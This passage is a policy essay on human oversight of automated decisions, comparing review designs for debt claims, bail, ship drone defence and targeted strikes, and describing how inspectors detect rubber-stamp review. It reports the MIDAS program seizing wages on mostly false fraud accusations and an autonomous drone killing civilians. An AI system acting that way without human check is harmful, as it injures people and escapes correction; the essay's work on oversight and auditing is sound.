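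Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan program called MIDAS, which accused people of unemployment fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many people didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

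The reviewers may have received different cases, so the gap in error rates doesn't measure their effect. Even if they halved the error rate, nearly half of the accusations they let through were false. Michigan needed a rule that would stop the program until it worked, because requiring only human review would have let it continue.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that promising human oversight often makes a bad algorithm look safe. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He thinks the evidence supports none of these approaches. Supervising an algorithm can be harder than deciding alone, because the supervisor has to judge predictions that are usually better than their own.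 He cites police in London who judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Before an agency could use a program, Green would require it to explain in writing why the program suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it. Researchers would first test members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the program. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

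How much the program may do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Green would let a trustworthy program make routine decisions mostly by itself, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. He would keep an untrustworthy program out of decisions that need a lot of discretion. In intermediate cases, humans would decide alone unless tests showed that the program helped.

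This burden of proof is sensible for new software, but it favours whoever makes the decisions now. Judges never had to prove that they predict well, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study predicted worse than a simple score. An agency should therefore test unaided humans on the same cases. If judges are wrong in 20% of cases when working alone and 15% with the program, the program helps, even if they miss most of its errors.

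### Options between a requirement and a ban

Requiring a human in every case spreads reviewers' time over both easy and hard cases. A law that provides a human only on request can concentrate that time where mistakes are more likely. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. If 30% of the people who received wrong decisions ask for a human, and 3% of the others do, the reviewer gets 60 wrong decisions and 294 right ones. The break-even ratio is 4.9 for those cases and 49 for all 10,000. The hypothetical reviewer from the break-even test has a ratio of about 13, so they would reduce errors by reviewing only the requested cases but add errors by reviewing everything.

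The other 140 people would be left with a wrong decision, and Green objects that even those who ask for a review do so only after the decision has hurt them. A legislature can reduce the harm by delaying the decision's effect until the deadline for objecting has passed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, European law gives no guidance on judging the quality of such a review, so the legislature should also specify what the reviewer must do.

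Another option is to send humans only the cases that the program marks as uncertain. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 30 of the errors. The hypothetical reviewer would correct 12 of those 30 and spoil about two of the other 70, leaving about 40 errors in total. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would leave 58.5. But a program can also make errors in cases it doesn't mark as uncertain. Software that relied on the outdated database entry for the school in Minab would probably not have marked that case. An understaffed agency could also change the threshold for uncertainty until hardly any cases reached a human, so someone outside the agency should have to approve changes to it.

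Checking a random sample of decisions can reveal mistakes that the program made with high confidence. A court that checks 200 of its 10,000 automatic orders will miss about 98% of the wrong ones, so the check gives each person little protection. But if the reviewers find four mistakes, the court can estimate that the error rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%, and one of the four may expose a fault that affected hundreds of people. The reviewers should decide each case before they see the program's answer. Sampling is a poor safeguard for drone strikes because most attacks would go unchecked until after they had killed people.

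The law can also restrict overrides. Requiring judges to explain each one discourages careless changes and leaves a record, but it makes agreeing with the recommendation easier than overriding it. Virginia's original bill avoided this by requiring reasons for either choice. A stricter law could list the permitted grounds for departing from a bail score, such as a mistake in the record or a threat to a witness. A list makes it harder to act on prejudice, but it excludes circumstances that nobody foresaw, which are often the reason for having a judge. Green says researchers still need to evaluate measures such as requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval.

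Green finds better support for having people record a preliminary decision before they see the program's suggestion. Experiments he cites found that this can improve the final result. Making a preliminary decision takes about as long as deciding without the program, so this approach suits bail hearings better than thousands of debt claims.

The limits a commander sets in advance on a weapon's area, duration and target type still apply if the enemy jams the communications link. But they can't account for a bus that arrives a minute after launch, so they need to be tight enough that little can change while the weapon is operating.

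DiNapoli wants advance control of this kind to count for more. He thinks the Pentagon should replace its "in the loop" standard with "meaningful human control", because a person can be "in the loop" while asleep and the phrase draws attention away from the engineers who designed and tested the weapon. Meaningful human control exists if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. By this standard, humans can control an automatic gun that nobody is operating, because engineers decided which objects it should treat as threats.

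The demand for understanding is an improvement, and DiNapoli would apply it to software that proposes targets, which the Pentagon's directive probably doesn't cover. But the three roles can't always replace one another. Engineers can test a weapon thoroughly and still not know who will be in a particular building on the day of a strike. Most of the definitions DiNapoli compares require that a human be able to intervene. He rejects that requirement, partly because armies already use weapons that don't meet it. That might justify an exception for some defensive weapons, but not dropping the requirement for planned strikes. A law would be clearer if it avoided both phrases and stated what each person must know, what they can stop and how much time they must have.

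Finally, a requirement for human review can lapse when the program becomes accurate enough and return if it gets worse. The hypothetical reviewer reduces errors only when the program is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. A court with that reviewer could drop the requirement once the whole plausible range for the program's error rate was below 7%, as it would be after four mistakes in a sample of 200 cases. It could restore review as soon as the error rate in a sample exceeded 7%, even if the true rate might be lower. Someone other than the agency or the supplier should measure the error rate, since both may want to save money on reviewers. This option suits reviewers whose only job is to reduce errors. The program's accuracy is not a reason to remove a human who is there to hear a defendant or to refuse an unlawful order.

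### Four decisions compared

Six questions help in choosing among these options. The table applies them to four decisions where software could produce the first answer.

| | Small money claim | Pretrial release | Ship's defence against drones | Planned strike on a named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the human for? | Hearing the debtor's side | Preventing needless detention and hearing the defendant | Sparing civilian and friendly aircraft | Checking identity and lawfulness, taking responsibility, being able to refuse |
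| Can anyone measure the error rate? | Yes, for the form; with effort, for the debt | Partly | Yes, in exercises | Rarely |
| What do errors cost? | Usually money | Liberty, or a new crime | Lives, whether the ship fires wrongly or fails to fire | Innocent lives, or an enemy who escapes |
| How much time is there? | Weeks | Hours | Seconds or minutes | Usually hours or days |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Mostly | Only by ending the detention | No | No |
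| What remedy is there? | Refund | Release, rarely compensation | Inquiry and compensation | Inquiry and compensation |

### A small money claim

When a creditor claims €600 for an unpaid invoice that the debtor doesn't dispute, the software checks that the form is complete and the sums add up. A clerk reading the same form would be no better able to tell whether the debtor owes the money, and spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 forms would take almost 1,700 hours. The law should therefore allow automatic orders so that courts can spend that time on disputed claims. The debtor should have a month to object, without having to give reasons, and a judge should decide every disputed claim afresh. The creditor shouldn't be able to collect anything before the month is over.

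The main danger is that the debtor never sees the letter, as happened with MIDAS. The court could ask its staff to contact 200 randomly chosen people who didn't reply. If four of them didn't owe the money, the arrangement would probably be acceptable, provided they could still get their orders cancelled. If 60 didn't owe it, a human should check evidence of the debt and proof that the letter arrived before the court issues each order. A judge should also approve each order if a creditor could use it to evict someone, or if the software started to decide disputed facts.

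### Pretrial release

For bail, the law can make it harder to detain someone than to release them. If the software recommended release, it would take effect at once unless the prosecutor asked for a hearing. A judge could detain someone only after hearing them and recording a preliminary decision without seeing the software's score. The judge could freely reject a recommendation to detain, but would have to give reasons and get a second judge's agreement to override a recommendation to release.

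This would give judges more time for the people who might be detained. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings lasted less than five minutes and the software recommended detention in about 16% of cases. At five minutes each, 1,000 hearings take about 83 hours. If judges spent those hours on the 160 people for whom the software recommended detention, each would get about 31 minutes. Hearings that prosecutors requested would take some of that time.

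The rule also avoids the problem in Dane County, where following the score would have meant more unnecessary bail. It assumes that the state needs a stronger reason to jail someone than to release them, which is a moral judgment that data can't settle. Evidence could still change the details:

- If a randomised trial found that judges with half an hour still detained the wrong people, two judges should have to agree to every detention.
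- If people whom the software released automatically committed more violent crimes than similar people whom judges released, a judge should decide the cases with violent charges.
- If the score wrongly recommended detention much more often for one racial group, and engineers couldn't fix it, the court should stop using the score.

### Defence of a ship against drones

A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 200 seconds. If a ship's radar detects one drone at that distance, an officer has time to identify it and approve the shot. With 20 drones, the officer has less than 10 seconds for each, because the gun also needs time. DiNapoli quotes a former operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as saying that pressing its authorisation button "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Approval at that speed is mostly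 a formality, so the law shouldn't treat it as the main protection for civilians.

The crew should approve each shot while they can keep up. When they can't, the captain should be able to switch to automatic fire, with someone watching who can stop the gun. Before the ship enters dangerous waters, the captain should set the area and heights in which the gun may fire automatically. Automatic fire should switch off after, say, 20 minutes unless the captain renews it.

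Such limits protect civilians less well when the targets are drones rather than missiles, because a rescue helicopter can fly as low and as slowly as a drone. If a rescue helicopter might be nearby, the captain should keep the approval rule unless tests show that the sensors can reliably tell it from a drone. The same applies when the targets are uncrewed attack boats and crewed fishing boats are common in the area. Faster drones would justify switching to automatic fire sooner.

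### A planned strike on a named person

A human officer should make a fresh decision on every planned strike against a named person, using evidence of the person's identity and activities that doesn't come from the software that proposed the name. A second person should look for reasons not to strike, a job nobody had before the Kabul strike. Someone must then watch the target until impact and have the authority to delay or cancel the strike. These checks can be worth having even if they block more lawful strikes than wrongful ones, because killing the wrong person is usually much worse than failing to hit a lawful target.

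An article on The Cove, a website for professional discussion in the Australian Army, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes procedures that units could try, including a second approver for riskier strikes, a warning when the AI's data or model is suspect, and five questions for the legal officer. The best question is whether the evidence shows that the target is lawful "independent of the AI".

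Thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each question, which is enough to confirm an earlier conclusion but not to reach a new one. The law should therefore require the independent check to be finished before the 90 seconds begin. If nobody has done the check when the chance to strike is about to pass, the commander should refuse the strike.

DiNapoli's example of an autonomous Reaper drone helps explain why the power to delay matters. The drone follows enemy fighters through a city and fires on a fairly quiet street, killing several civilians, even though an empty clearing is a block away. He treats the attack as lawful but thinks a human might have waited. The duty to take precautions arguably required the drone to wait if it could have done so without losing its target.

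The officer could do a shorter check if the person was about to launch an attack, but would still need some independent evidence. If tests showed that software identified people better than officers did, the army could let the software block strikes that officers proposed, so that both had to agree. If officers in exercises kept approving wrong names even with enough time and evidence, the army should stop using the software to propose names.

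### What an inspector would see

Suppose a county adopts the bail rule and it works well for six months. Then arrests rise, a judge retires, and a clerk starts printing the score on the front of each file to save time. The judges still hold hearings and sign orders, so the county reports full compliance. An inspector could use the computer logs and court files to find out whether the judges are still deciding.

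The inspector might first notice that the judges almost never override the software, which is suspicious only if the override rate is low compared with the software's error rate. If software is wrong in a share e of cases and reviewers change a share r of its outputs, they correct at most r/e of its errors. For example, if a random sample shows the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and judges override only 0.5%, they correct at most 5% of its errors. If the software is wrong in just 1% of cases, judges with the same override rate could be correcting half of its errors.

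Some official guidance in Europe treats reviewers' frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that the machine is really deciding. Green replies that if a program needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. An override quota would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct answers.

The inspector can learn more from review times by comparing them with the files. If a judge signed 40 detention orders between 4.50 and 5.00 on a Friday afternoon, they took an average of 15 seconds each. That may be innocent, for example if the judge had considered the orders earlier in the day. But if the log also shows that the judge never opened the defence lawyers' letters, the judge can't have weighed them. Long review times prove little, since a judge can leave a file open during lunch.

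Copied reasons also don't prove that a judge failed to check the record, because courts often use standard wording. A copied mistake is much stronger evidence. If the software gives the wrong date for a missed hearing and the judge's reasons repeat it, the judge probably didn't check.

The most direct test is to add recommendations the inspector knows are wrong. If judges catch only five of 50, they are probably missing most of the software's similar errors too. The inspector must use invented cases or step in before an order takes effect, and an army should run this test only in exercises. The inspector should also compare overrides by racial group, as Green recommends.

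When an inspector finds empty review, punishing the reviewer may not fix the cause. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's controls let steering pass between stations, and the notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. In the invented county, the inspector should first ask about each judge's caseload and the score on the front of the file.

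The law must also specify who may inspect. The EU's AI Act bars market regulators from interfering with judges' work, so a judicial council or a senior court would be a better inspector for courts. For strikes, the inspector should come from outside the chain of command that approved them and have access to the original video and logs. The law should give the agency a deadline to fix empty review, for instance by hiring more reviewers or reducing the number of cases. If reviewers still miss most of the planted errors by then, the agency should have to stop using the software for those decisions.
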